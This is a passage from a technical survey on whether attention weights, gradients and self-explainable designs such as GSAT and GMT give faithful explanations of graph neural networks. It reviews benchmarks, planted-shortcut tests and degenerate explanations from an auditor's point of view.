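If flat attention gives poor explanations, a developer could train the model to concentrate it. Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025) did this in *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, using simulated teams of three to five robots. Each robot is a node, the edges are communication links, and the model outputs every robot's next action instead of a class. The tasks were to reach assigned places without colliding, to pass through a gap in a wall in formation, and to find a hidden landmark.

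The researchers added the entropy of the attention weights to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, H(\alpha), \qquad H(\alpha) = -\sum_i \alpha_i \log \alpha_i$$

Entropy is high when attention is spread out. For five robots, it is 1.61 if all the weights are equal, and 0.22 if one weight is 0.96 and the other four are 0.01 each. The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly training discourages spreading attention out.

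They compared three explanations of each model: the attention weights, GNNExplainer, and GraphMask, which searches for the smallest set of edges that keeps the output nearly the same. One measure, delta fidelity, takes the change in the output after removing the explanation and subtracts the change after keeping only the explanation, so explanations score higher when they are both necessary and sufficient. Another, which Kailas and colleagues call unfaithfulness, measures how far the output distribution moves when only the explanation is kept, so lower values are better.

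Without the penalty, GNNExplainer tended to have the best delta fidelity, followed by attention and then GraphMask. Attention and GNNExplainer had about the same unfaithfulness, with attention slightly better in five of the nine combinations of task and team size. With the penalty, attention was the best of the three on both measures in all tasks. GNNExplainer's results were mixed.

The penalty did little harm to performance overall. With five robots, the success rate on the navigation task was 0.80 without the penalty and 0.90 with it. But teams of four averaged 135 steps to find the landmark with the penalty and 95 without it, though both figures varied widely between runs.

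Several features of this setting favoured attention. Each model had a single GATv2 layer, so no earlier message passing had mixed the robots' observations. The test also turned attention weights into soft edges, so a weight of 0.2 became an edge of strength 0.2 in the explanation and 0.8 in the graph that remained after removing the explanation. Five equal weights therefore give an explanation weaker than its complement, even if the robot used all five messages equally. Some of the improvement may come from avoiding this effect.

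Kailas and colleagues also argue theoretically that concentrated attention makes the explanation and its complement more different as graphs. They measure the distance between the two as $\sum |2\alpha_{ij} - 1|$, which doesn't change until some weight exceeds one half. As they note, this distance provides no training signal near equal weights, so they penalise entropy instead. A large distance between two graphs also doesn't guarantee a large difference between the model's outputs on them, so most of the evidence here comes from the experiments.

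A result from a different kind of model also suggests that sparse weights can identify influential neighbours. *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (2026) describes a classifier that learns sparse weights for a node's neighbours in a hypergraph, where one edge can join many nodes. On one dataset, removing the neighbour with the largest weight lowered the predicted probability 12.2 times as much as removing a random neighbour. For the top ten neighbours, the ratio was 3.0. The effect was weaker but still significant on a second dataset.

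Training with a penalty that concentrates attention is thus promising for a developer who expects an audit. It doesn't help an auditor who receives a model trained without the penalty, because adding it means training a new model that may decide cases differently. The auditor would also have to check that a concentrated weight isn't an attention sink.

### Gradients on graph models

An auditor who distrusts attention may turn to gradients, which did better than attention in several of the text experiments. In *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested gradient explanations on graphs as part of a broader safety benchmark. For eight types of model on eight datasets, they ranked the edges within two steps of a node by gradient and took the top 10% as the explanation. They combined necessity and sufficiency into a score out of 100 and subtracted the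 score of an equally large random set of edges.

Only GFT (31.3), GraphSAGE (27.2) and GIT (24.3) had a large average lead over random edges. The other models averaged 14 or less. GFT and GIT are both pretrained on many graphs, while GraphSAGE is an older message-passing model. Guo and colleagues conclude that only a small subset of models consistently yields gradient explanations that beat random edges. GAT's explanations beat random edges by 11.3 on Cora and 25.8 on WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, but by only 3.4 on Citeseer.

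The benchmark didn't test attention weights, and its scores aren't comparable with GAtt's correlations, so it can't show whether GAtt or gradients suit GAT better. Both methods worked well for some models and poorly for others, so an auditor has to test whichever one they use on the model being audited, at least by comparing it with random edges.

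## Tests on graphs whose right answer is known

The result of a perturbation test depends partly on how the tester weakens an edge. Some researchers avoid this problem by building graphs in which they know which part determines the label. They train a classifier on such a graph and check whether an explanation identifies that part, known as the ground-truth explanation.

### Motifs, paths and the AUROC score

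*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) introduced BA-Shapes, a much-used example. It is a random network of 300 nodes with 80 house-shaped patterns, or motifs, attached. Each house has five nodes, four in a square and one as the roof. The classifier must label every node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as part of the random network. For a node in a house, the ground-truth explanation is the set of edges in that house.

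Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) built another, called Infection, for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. A few nodes in a random graph are infected, and the classifier must predict how many steps each other node is from the nearest infected one. Nodes too far away for the model's layers to reach an infected node form a single class. The ground-truth explanation is the shortest path from an infected node to the node being classified. Some nodes have several equally short paths, so testers score only nodes with a single shortest path. In the version that Shin and colleagues used for three-layer models, 974 of the 5,000 nodes qualified.

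The usual score is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. This is the chance that a ground-truth edge ranks above an edge outside the ground truth, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. Suppose the path from E through D to A determined A's label in the network of five bank accounts. The two payments on that path would be relevant and the other two irrelevant, giving four pairs to compare. In the two-layer GAT, layer-averaged attention ranks B's payment above D's, so it gets three of the four pairs right and scores 0.75. GAtt, which multiplies attention weights along paths, gets all four right and scores 1.

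Knyazev and colleagues chose AUROC because some alternatives give too high a score when all the attention falls on one node or spreads evenly over all of them. AUROC can still make an explanation look better than it is if relevant edges are rare. With 100 irrelevant edges, a score of 0.95 means that each relevant edge has, on average, five irrelevant ones ranked above it. An auditer who looks only at the three darkest edges on the map might not see a relevant one.

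### Early results for attention

Ying and colleagues included layer-averaged attention as a baseline for their own tool, and later studies copied this.

*Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, 2020) tested attention on a wider range of tasks. Besides BA-Shapes and two similar graphs, it used molecules labelled by the chemical groups they contain, for example by whether they have both a fluoride and a carbonyl group. The data for that task had equal numbers of molecules with both groups, with only the first, with only the second, and with neither, so a model could not predict the label reliably from one group alone. The paper compared explanations only for the most accurate tenth of its models, all of which exceeded 95% in predictive performance.

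They report that attention "performed poorly". The best methods were integrated gradients and class activation mapping (CAM), which multiplies each node's final vector by the weights of the output layer. Unlike an attention weight, CAM therefore accounts for the node's vector and whether the output layer uses it to raise or lower the class score.

The way Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues converted attention into node scores may have contributed to the poor result. The ground-truth explanations were sets of atoms, so they gave half of each edge's attention to the atom at each end. But the weights on the edges into an atom always sum to 1, so incoming edges add the same amount to every atom's score. Only outgoing edges can make the scores differ, and they tend to favour atoms with many bonds. Most other explanation methods also did worse on GAT than on other models, which suggests that the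 problem was not only with attention. The researchers acknowledge that they tried only one way of using attention and that others might work better.

### Attention over nodes, with and without supervision

Knyazev and colleagues studied what attention pooling learns, using tasks where the correct attention weights are known. In the simplest task, each node is red, green or blue and the model has to count the green nodes, so all the attention should go to those nodes. In another, the model counts triangles, and each node should receive attention in proportion to the number of triangles it belongs to. The third task uses images of handwritten digits, each divided into up to 75 patches that serve as nodes. The patches that contain ink should share the attention equally.

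The researchers trained some models with no guidance on attention and others with the correct attention as an extra training target. They also tried a substitute for use when nobody knows the correct attention. They trained a model without attention, removed each node in turn, and computed

$$\alpha_i^{WS} = \frac{|y_i - y|}{\sum_j |y_j - y|}$$

where $y$ is the model's output for the full graph and $y_i$ its output without node $i$. A second model, with attention, then learned to match these scores. The AUROC ranges below cover the different model types:

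| Source of the node scores | Colours | Triangles | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention learned without guidance | 0.67–0.79 | 0.63–0.77 | 0.52–0.78 |
| Attention trained on the correct answer | 1.00 | 0.76–0.97 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Attention trained on node-removal scores | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Node removal in models without attention | 0.99–1.00 | 0.77–0.79 | 0.71–0.72 |

Attention trained without guidance often identified the relevant nodes poorly, even in the colour task, where a single feature marks them. Removing nodes from the graphs given to a model without attention usually identified them as well or better. The colour task suits node removal unusually well, though, because removing a green node lowers the correct count by one and removing any other node leaves it unchanged.

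Much of the trouble came from the random values with which training starts. In the colour task, attention depends on three learned numbers, one per colour, and the ideal setting is (0, 1, 0). Knyazev and colleagues trained 100 models from random starting points and never saw one recover from poorly initialised attention. The reason lies in the product $Z = \alpha X$ that defines attention pooling. When training adjusts the parameters $w$ that produce a node's vector, the size of the adjustment depends on

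$$\frac{\partial Z_i}{\partial w} = \alpha_i\,\frac{\partial X_i}{\partial w}$$

A node with a low weight has little influence on what the model learns, so early mistakes tend to reinforce themselves. When the models were trained on the correct attention, the starting point affected only how long they took to reach perfect accuracy.

An auditor can't infer from high accuracy on familiar data that a model's attention is on the right nodes. One type of model counted green nodes perfectly on graphs of the size it had trained on, but its attention had an average AUROC of only 0.79 across all the test graphs and varied widely between runs. On larger graphs, its accuracy fell to 11%.

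An attention map with a low AUROC here can still be faithful to the model. A map that highlights red nodes, for example, may accurately describe a model that counts badly. Accuracy over all the test graphs approached 100% only when attention was almost perfect, which suggests that the models depended on the nodes they attended to.

### Attention against other explainers

Shin and colleagues returned to BA-Shapes and Infection with three-layer models. They compared GAtt and layer-averaged attention with gradient methods and with tools that learn an explanation for a finished model. One of these tools, FastDnX, trains a simpler model to imitate the classifier and explains that instead. The AUROC scores include:

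| Explanation method | BA-Shapes, GAT | BA-Shapes, GATv2 | Infection, GAT | Infection, GATv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAtt | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.998 | 0.86 |
| Layer-averaged attention | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Plain gradient | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| PGExplainer | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
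| GraphMask | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| FastDnX | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Random scores | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

On Infection, layer-averaged attention from GATv2 was no better than random, even though the model classified 99.9% of test nodes correctly. Averaged attention from GAT was more informative, although that model's accuracy was lower, at 92.7%. GAtt recovered much of the information missing from GATv2's averaged attention, but it still did worse on GATv2 than on GAT, as it had in the perturbation tests. Every other method except PGExplainer also did worse on GATv2 on Infection, which suggests that this model was harder to explain in general.

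GAtt had the best score on Infection for both models and came close to the best on BA-Shapes. The performance of most other methods depended heavily on the graph. FastDnX was nearly perfect at finding houses but close to random at finding infection paths with GATv2. Integrated gradients did much better on Infection than on BA-Shapes, where the features describe only the graph's structure. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues had likewise recommended a different gradient method for graphs with only structural features.

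Some of GAtt's success may come from its preference for edges near the target node, since the ground-truth edges in both graphs are also close to the target. Shin and colleagues noticed that GAtt strongly favoured the nearest edges even within a house. As in their perturbation tests, they did not include a baseline without learned weights. In the few Infection cases they illustrate, GAtt highlighted the correct path less clearly with SuperGAT.

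High scores on constructed graphs may also be a poor guide to performance elsewhere. Tortorella (2025) argues that generated datasets are so easy that they make explanation methods look better than they are, while realistic datasets with known answers are so scarce that chance can decide a comparison between methods. Tortorella proposes automatically deriving graphs with known explanations from real classification tasks.

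### When the model takes another route

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer object that all these scores assume the model uses the part of the graph its designers intended. Training rewards only correct labels, so if several patterns lead to the same label, the model may have learned one that the designers did not consider. A faithful explanation will then disagree with the ground truth. A low score could therefore mean either that the explanation is wrong about the model or that the designers were wrong about which pattern the model uses.

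For BA-Shapes, for example, *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that the whole house leads to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, but so do the square and the triangle inside it. Suppose a model identifies houses by the triangle alone, and an explanation gives the triangle's three edges a score of 1 and all other edges 0. The right answer includes all six edges of the house, so the other three tie with the edges outside the house, and the AUROC is 0.75. This completely faithful explanation would score lower than layer-averaged attention did in the comparison by Shin and colleagues.

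Their version of BA-Shapes also gives the model a shortcut, because each node's features include its number of connections. If we ignore the edge that attaches a house to the network, a roof node has two neighbours with three connections each, while a bottom node has one neighbour with three and one with two. A model can therefore distinguish the roof from the bottom using only the features of immediate neighbours, without the rest of the house.

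This objection applies less to Infection. Suppose the only infected node within three steps of a target is three steps away, along a single path. In a three-layer model, information about that node can reach the target only along that path. Deleting any edge on it would make the target indistinguishable from a node with no infected node within three steps. An accurate model therefore has to use the ground-truth edges for such targets, so GATv2's score of 0.47 is good evidence against layer averaging. The same score on BA-Shapes would have been harder to interpret.

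*BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark of explanation methods, also warns that it can be unclear whether a model used the ground truth in its decision. *Zorro* (2021) compares collecting a true explanation to asking a trained model "what it was thinking about". One response is to test the ground truth itself. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* proposes finding the most compact motif that leads a particular network to the correct class, and using that as the answer. *GInX-Eval* (2023) evaluates the ground truth as if it came from another explanation method, alongside random scores and an inverted ground truth.

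Researchers disagree about how much the problem matters in practice. *GInX-Eval* found that faithfulness scores were inconsistent with accuracy against the ground truth. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* found a strong positive correlation between agreement with the ground truth and a combined score for necessity and sufficiency on three datasets, including BA-Shapes. Agreement with the known answer may thus be a reasonable substitute for a faithfulness test on some graphs, but an auditor cannot know in advance whether a new graph is one of them.

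Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson (2025), in *A True-to-the-model Benchmark for Edge-level Attributions of GNN Explainers*, address the lack of reliable ground truth with a benchmark meant to reflect the model instead of the designers' expectations. They found that explanation methods often identify unimportant edges as important, and that some are numerically unstable. In an audit, each false positive could send an investigator after an account that had no effect on the decision.

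Agreement with the ground truth doesn't prove faithfulness either. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, it shows that an explanation is plausible, since it matches what the designers expected. A method that always favours nearby edges could match the ground truth whatever the model had learned. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues controlled for this by applying their methods to untrained models with random parameters, where the explanations scored no better than chance on average. The same control would be particularly informative for GAtt, because it favours nearby edges whether or not the model has been trained.

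The model's errors are another reason for caution. The GAT that Shin and colleagues tested on Infection mislabelled about 7% of test nodes. It may have missed the infection path for some of these nodes, or used the path and miscounted the steps. An explanation that always highlights the correct path would score perfectly on them without showing which mistake the model made.

### Planting a shortcut

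An auditor usually wants to know whether a model relies on something it shouldn't, and researchers can test for this by planting a misleading clue in the training data. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues labelled molecules only by whether they contained a chemical group P, but gradually increased the share of P-containing training molecules that also contained a second group, Q. As that share rose, the models became worse at recognising P on its own and better at recognising the pair. The researchers then checked whether explanations increasingly highlighted both groups. Those from CAM and integrated gradients did so most consistently.

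Their scoring still assumed that models used both groups. If P and Q always occur together, a model could rely on Q alone, and a faithful explanation that highlighted only Q would score lower. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer's objection therefore applies to planted clues too.

Sahoo and Mishra (2026), in *GRAFT*, planted a node feature instead of a chemical group. They added a yes-or-no feature to every node in networks such as citation graphs, and set it to "yes" for about 95% of nodes in one class and 5% of the others. After training a new model, they computed integrated gradients for ten varied nodes from each class and ranked the features by average importance. They then checked whether the planted feature was among the top 20 for its class.

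The planted feature ranked in the top three for all 11 combinations of dataset and model, and first in nine, including all five that used GAT. These results come from one random seed. In further tests, the method still detected the feature when it was much less closely tied to the class, down to the point where about 60% of nodes in the class and 40% of the others had it.

This is closer to an auditor's question than finding a house, but Sahoo and Mishra acknowledge that counting which features are common in the class would also have found the planted one. They argue that gradients add evidence that the model uses the feature. A more demanding test would include a second model that was trained without the feature and ignores it. A faithful method should not list the feature for that model, though a frequency count still would.

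The rankings also varied a lot when the researchers retrained the same kind of model from different random starting points. For GAT on Citeseer, the average Jaccard overlap between the top-20 lists was 0.11, or about four shared features. The models may have relied on different features, in which case the lists should differ. Either way, an auditor can't assume that a feature ranking for one trained model still applies after retraining.

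The GRAFT results provide no direct evidence about attention maps, because GRAFT ranks node features and edge attention does not. A high weight on B's payment to A can't show whether the model reacted to B's fraud reports or to some other fact about B. To test attention in a similar way, a researcher would have to plant a misleading edge. In a money-laundering model, for example, the training data could include payments from one harmless grocer to most of the laundering accounts. After training, the researcher would delete those payments to confirm that the model relied on them, which would answer Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer's objection. The researcher would then check how highly the attention map had ranked the payments. But the test requires training a new model, so it can show only whether attention reveals shortcuts in models of that kind, and the auditor would still have to examine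 the deployed model separately.

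## Classifiers built to predict only from what their attention selects

If attention weights inside a network are an unreliable guide to its output, a developer can instead build a network whose attention controls what the classifier receives. Such a model, called a self-explainable graph network, has two parts that developers train together. An extractor $e$ scores the nodes or edges of the input graph $G$ and selects a subgraph $R$, and a classifier $g$ predicts the label from that subgraph:

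$$f(G) = g(R), \qquad R = e(G) \subseteq G$$

The selected subgraph is also the explanation. If the extractor passes on only B's payment from the network of five bank accounts and the classifier flags A, the payments from C and D cannot have influenced the classifier, because it never received them. An attention map of an ordinary graph attention network does not guarantee that the payments it leaves unhighlighted had no influence on the classifier.

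### How GSAT learns its edge gates

Most later work on this design uses GSAT, short for graph stochastic attention, as a point of comparison. Miao and colleagues built it after concluding from published experiments on text models that attention "often cannot provide faithful interpretation". They also distrusted tools that explain a model after it has been trained. On the MUTAG molecules, two such tools found the right chemical groups in the first five to ten rounds of their own training, then lost them as they fitted the model's outputs more closely.

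GSAT's edge gates are the probabilities $p_{uv}$ with which it keeps each edge during training. It computes them after message passing over the whole graph, then makes an independent random draw for each edge. Gradients can't pass through a yes-or-no draw, so GSAT uses a smooth approximation called the Gumbel-softmax. The same message-passing network then processes the thinned graph and a final layer predicts the label, so the extractor and the classifier share everything except their last layers.

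Training minimises the classification loss plus a penalty on information:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \beta \sum_{(u,v)} c(p_{uv}), \qquad c(p) = p\,\ln(p/r) + q\,\ln\big(q/(1-r)\big)$$

The sum covers all edges, and $c(p)$ is the penalty for an edge that GSAT keeps with probability $p$ and drops with probability $q = 1-p$. $\beta$ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and $r$ is a probability that the developer chooses, 0.7 by default. An edge with $p = r$ has no penalty. With $r = 0.7$, $c(p)$ is 0.12 at $p = 0.9$, 0.36 at $p = 1$ and 1.20 at $p = 0$. Always dropping an edge is therefore penalized more than always keeping it, so the penalty doesn't simply favor small explanations. It pushes $p$ towards 0.7 for every edge, while the classification loss pushes $p$ higher for the edges that the classifier needs every time. After training, the user ranks the edges by $p$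 and takes the top ones as the explanation.

When Miao and colleagues removed the random draws and used $p$ directly as the edge's weight in training, performance fell more than in any other variant. It fell less when they kept the draws but removed the penalty, though the results then varied a lot between runs.

GSAT outperformed three separate explanation tools on graphs where the correct explanation is known. Its AUROC was 0.99 on BA-2Motifs (random graphs labelled by whether they contain a house or a ring), above 0.99 on MUTAG and 0.83 on handwritten digits turned into graphs. The best of the three tools reached 0.93, 0.62 and 0.73 on the same datasets. With the same underlying network, GSAT classified 96.2% of the digits correctly, compared with 95.7% for the plain model.

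Miao and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Suppose every graph contains a subgraph $G^*$ that determines the label, apart from noise unrelated to the graph, and that the label in turn determines $G^*$. Then selecting $R = G^*$ maximises

$$I(R;Y) - \beta\, I(R;G)$$

for any $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, and $Y$ is the label. The first term rewards a selection for revealing the label, and the second penalises it for what it reveals about the graph. The condition that the label determines $G^*$ is strict. Miao and colleagues' own example of solubility breaks it, because hydroxyl and amino groups both make molecules soluble, so knowing that a molecule dissolves doesn't reveal which group it contains.

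Agreement with a known answer tests plausibility, and early measurements of faithfulness were much less encouraging. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, tested three kinds of self-explainable model on four datasets. One of them, GISST, uses an extractor with a penalty on size. They gave each model only its own explanation and measured how often its prediction changed from correct to wrong or from wrong to correct, then did the same with random subgraphs of equal size. GISST's explanations did better than random subgraphs on three of the four datasets, though results varied widely between runs. On the house-and-ring graphs, the rate was 0.14 against 0.32 for random subgraphs, but on molecules labelled by whether they reach the brain, it was 0.29 against 0.21. The other two kinds also had mixed results, but they match graphs to learned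 examples instead of extracting a subgraph first, so those results are weaker evidence about this design.

### Selections that are only partial

GSAT's classifier doesn't strictly receive only the edges its attention selects. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?* that models of this kind usually predict from a "soft" subgraph, which is the whole graph with each edge weighted by its probability. An edge that the penalty has pushed to 0.7 still carries messages at 70% strength, but an explanation made up of the edges with scores near 1 would leave it out.

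Their main objection concerns what the probabilities mean. If $p_i$ is the chance that edge $i$ belongs to the explanation, the prediction should be the average of the classifier's outputs over all the subgraphs that could be drawn:

$$F(p; G) = \sum_{R \subseteq G} g(R) \prod_{i \in R} p_i \prod_{i \notin R} (1-p_i)$$

Chen and colleagues call this average prediction the subgraph multilinear extension. Computing it exactly for a graph with $m$ edges takes $2^m$ runs of the classifier, which is over a million for 20 edges. The soft subgraph replaces this average with one prediction on an average graph, and the two can disagree. Suppose a classifier flags A if at least two of the three payments to A remain, and each payment has a 0.6 probability of being kept. About 65% of random draws would keep two or more payments, so the averaged prediction favours a flag. The soft subgraph contains all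 three payments at strength 0.6, so a classifier that adds up the strengths gets 1.8, which is below 2, and doesn't flag A.

They prove that the two calculations differ even in a network without nonlinear functions, as long as it has more than one layer. One reason is that a signal can cross the same edge twice, out in one layer and back in the next. If the edge has a probability of 0.5, the signal returns intact in half of the draws, for an average of 0.5. In the soft graph, each crossing halves the signal, so it returns at 0.25.

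Chen and colleagues adapted Jain and Wallace's idea of replacing the attention weights. They swapped a trained model's edge scores for random ones with a similar average and spread, and measured how far the class probabilities moved. On both datasets they plotted, the house-and-ring graphs and MUTAG, GSAT's probabilities moved only a half to a third as far as those of a model that averaged its predictions over 10 or 100 sampled subgraphs. So the complaint about text models, that changing the weights can have little effect on the output, applies to some extent to GSAT too.

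Their remedy, GMT, has two versions. GMT-sam draws many subgraphs during training and averages the predictions. The developer then freezes the extractor and trains a new classifier on its selections, so the finished model doesn't need repeated sampling. GMT-lin applies the edge weights in only one round of message passing, which removes the problem of double crossings. They tested both on Spurious-Motif, a set of artificial graphs in which one motif determines the class but the background also matches the class in much of the training data. The AUROC scores against the known answers were:

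| Dataset | GSAT | GMT-lin | GMT-sam |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Spurious-Motif, moderate bias | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Spurious-Motif, strong bias | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

With moderate bias, GMT-sam also raised accuracy on new graphs from 47% to 60%. Nearly all of that gain came from training the new classifier, since GMT-sam with its original classifier was no more accurate than GSAT. Training a new classifier for GSAT in the same way didn't help, which suggests that GMT-sam's selections were better. But only 57% of the five edges that GMT-sam scored highest in each graph belonged to the right motif, compared with 47% for GSAT.

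GMT-lin has a drawback for an auditor. Its earlier rounds of message passing run over the whole graph without edge weights, so by the time the weights apply, a selected node's vector may already contain the features of nodes outside the selection. The same kind of mixing made attention hard to interpret in text models, and higher agreement with the known answer does not remove it.

### The smallest selection that keeps the label

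GMT makes the prediction depend more closely on the selection, but an auditor also needs to know what kind of subgraph the training favours. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) worked this out for several models, including GSAT and GMT, in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*. They assume a model with perfect accuracy, an extractor whose scores are always at their minimum or maximum, and a classifier that gives the right label to any graph, including a fragment. Under these conditions, the training loss reaches its minimum exactly when the extractor selects the smallest subgraph that keeps the label, which they call a trivial explanation.

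Selecting the smallest subgraph that keeps the label works very well for some tasks. If a graph counts as positive because it contains a certain motif, that subgraph is the motif itself, and nothing added around it can change the prediction. Much of the research on explaining graph classifiers uses tasks of this kind, including the house-and-ring graphs on which GSAT did very well.

Other rules produce much less informative explanations. One classifier might flag a network if it contains at least one payment, and another only if every account takes part in a payment. A single payment and its two accounts satisfy both rules, so when both classifiers flag a network, any one payment in it is a trivial explanation for either flag. An auditor could not tell from the explanations which rule the model followed. Under the first rule, the explanation can also fail the test of necessity completely,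 because the network is still flagged if other payments remain after the selected one is deleted.

A rule that compares two quantities has a similar problem. Suppose a classifier flags a graph if it has more blue nodes than red ones. It will also flag a single blue node, since one is more than none. The trivial explanation for a graph with 60 blue and 40 red nodes is therefore one blue node, but most of the graphs that the classifier doesn't flag also contain blue nodes.

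### An explanation that only signals the answer

In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that the classifier labels each fragment as the true rule would. Training rewards the extractor and classifier for getting the label right together, so the extractor can learn to signal the label with a fragment unrelated to the rule, and the classifier can learn to decode that signal.

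Their example adds two nodes to every graph of red and blue nodes. One is green, the other is violet, and neither has any connections. The label is still positive if blue nodes outnumber red ones. Now let the extractor and classifier work as follows:

| Colours in the graph | What the extractor selects | What the classifier predicts |
|---|---|---|
| More blue than red | The violet node | Positive |
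| At least as many red as blue | The green node | Negative |

The predictions are always correct, because the extractor has already counted the colours and the classifier only has to map violet to "positive" and green to "negative". But the explanation is a single node that is present in every graph of both classes, so nobody could infer the label from knowing that a graph contains a violet node. The explanation leaves out the red and blue nodes, which did determine the prediction. Azzolin and colleagues call explanations degenerate when they encode the predicted label but show nothing the model used to work it out.

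In fraud detection, the two nodes could be a tax office and an electricity company that appear in every customer's network. The model would highlight the tax office whenever it had found laundering elsewhere, so a compliance officer might investigate the tax office first.

The general theorem applies when every graph contains the same anchor set, a collection of nodes with one for each class. Azzolin and colleagues also assume that the graph fully determines the label, the extractor's scores take only two values, and the explanation is never empty. Under these conditions, an extractor that selects the correct class's anchor node and a classifier that predicts the class from that node can together reach the lowest possible expected loss. The theorem covers GSAT, GMT-lin, SMGNN (which penalises the size of the selection) and two other designs.

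For GSAT, the proof starts with the classification loss, which is zero because every prediction is correct and fully confident. Azzolin and colleagues score nodes instead of edges, but the penalty has the same form. A node with a score of $r$ adds nothing to the penalty, and a selected node, with a score of 1, adds $\beta\ln(1/r)$. The explanation can't be empty, so it must select at least one node. The code selects exactly one, so no other explanation can have a lower penalty. With $r = 0.7$ the penalty is $0.36\beta$, while an explanation that selected all 60 blue nodes in the earlier graph would have a penalty 60 times as large.

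This also exposes a gap in Miao and colleagues' guarantee. They proved that the true pattern $G^*$ maximises the information objective, but other selections can maximise it as well. Suppose the two labels are equally common. The choice between green and violet then reveals one bit about the label and one bit about the graph, so the objective equals $1 - \beta$ bits, its highest possible value. A true pattern that met all of their conditions would get the same score, so the objective can't distinguish the reason for a label from a selection that merely signals it.

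The meaning of the code is also arbitrary, because swapping green and violet in both parts of the model doesn't change any prediction. Two equally accurate models could therefore give the same explanation for opposite labels.

Real datasets may have no node that appears in every graph, so Azzolin and colleagues extend the result to subgraphs. It is enough that the possible signals fall into separate groups, one for each class, and that every graph contains at least one signal from its own class's group. If no signal is larger than the real reason for the label, a model that uses the signals has an expected loss no higher than that of a model that reveals the real reason. Training therefore favors a code most when the real evidence is spread over much of the graph.

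The theorem shows only that a degenerate model can be optimal, not that training will find one. For GSAT, the proof also assumes the classifier can compare the scores of the two anchor nodes directly. During training, however, it works from random draws, and with $r = 0.7$ the unselected node would be present in about 70% of them. That should make the code harder to learn than the proof suggests, though a smaller $r$ would make it easier.

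Text models had the same problem years earlier. Azzolin and colleagues trace it to 2019 work on classifiers that select a few words and then predict from them. The selection could encode the label through trivial patterns such as punctuation. One proposed remedy was to use a single encoder for both selecting and predicting. GSAT does this, but Azzolin and colleagues' experiments suggest it isn't enough.

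### How often it happens in ordinary training

Azzolin and colleagues trained GSAT, SMGNN and a third model, DIR, each with its normal loss. The theorem does not cover DIR, because DIR keeps a fixed share of the nodes. The researchers' test for explanations rejects one if restoring some of the left-out nodes and edges changes the prediction. The fourth dataset, SST2P, consists of short texts labelled by sentiment and turned into graphs of words, with one comma and one full stop added to each graph as isolated nodes.

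| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Explanations rejected | What the explanations tended to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | GSAT | 100.0% | 59.3% | – |
| | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | Green and violet nodes |
| | DIR, keeping 1% | 98.0% | 70.2% | Green and violet nodes |
| Handwritten digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | The digit |
| | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | Background |
| MUTAG | GSAT | 80.6% | 64.5% | Single atoms |
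| | SMGNN | 77.9% | 75.2% | Single atoms |
| SST2P | GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% | The whole graph |
| | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | Emotional words |
| | DIR, keeping 10% | 82.5% | 49.5% | Punctuation and common words |

Degenerate explanations clearly arise without anyone intending them. In the most striking case, cutting DIR's selection on the red and blue nodes from 50% of the nodes to 1% lowered its accuracy by only about two percentage points. One or two nodes aren't enough to determine which colour is in the majority, so the extractor must have computed that and passed on the result. SMGNN's explanations on the digits were just as uninformative. It classified about 87% of the images correctly while highlighting the background, and its AUROC against the true digit was 0.43, worse than random.

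Ordinary training can also produce good explanations. GSAT picked out the digits, with an AUROC of 0.83, and SMGNN highlighted words such as those that express emotion. But GSAT's perfect result on SST2P is no use to an auditor, because GSAT returned the entire graph as its explanation and left nothing out for the test to restore.

The 2.4% and 99.5% results on the digits are not a fair comparison of the two models, because Azzolin and colleagues tuned SMGNN and DIR to give smaller explanations but left GSAT's settings alone. For the digits and MUTAG, they made SMGNN's size penalty 100 times as strong as in their standard training. They didn't change its settings for SST2P, where it did well. This suggests that the pressure for small explanations contributes to the problem, though four datasets are too few to separate its effect from other differences between the tasks. A developer who increases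 the penalty to get a tidier map for an auditor may make the map less informative.

The rejection rates aren't exact counts of degenerate explanations either, because restoring only part of a graph can produce an input unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may change the prediction. The MUTAG results need particular caution because the findings differ. Miao and colleagues reported near-perfect agreement between GSAT's edge scores and the known chemical groups, but Azzolin and colleagues found that GSAT emphasised individual atoms with little connection to the label. The two studies used different underlying networks, and one scored bonds while the other scored atoms. In Miao and colleagues' test, the known answer also covered only the molecules that cause mutations. A good result for one implementation of GSAT evidently doesn't carry over to another, even on the same molecules.

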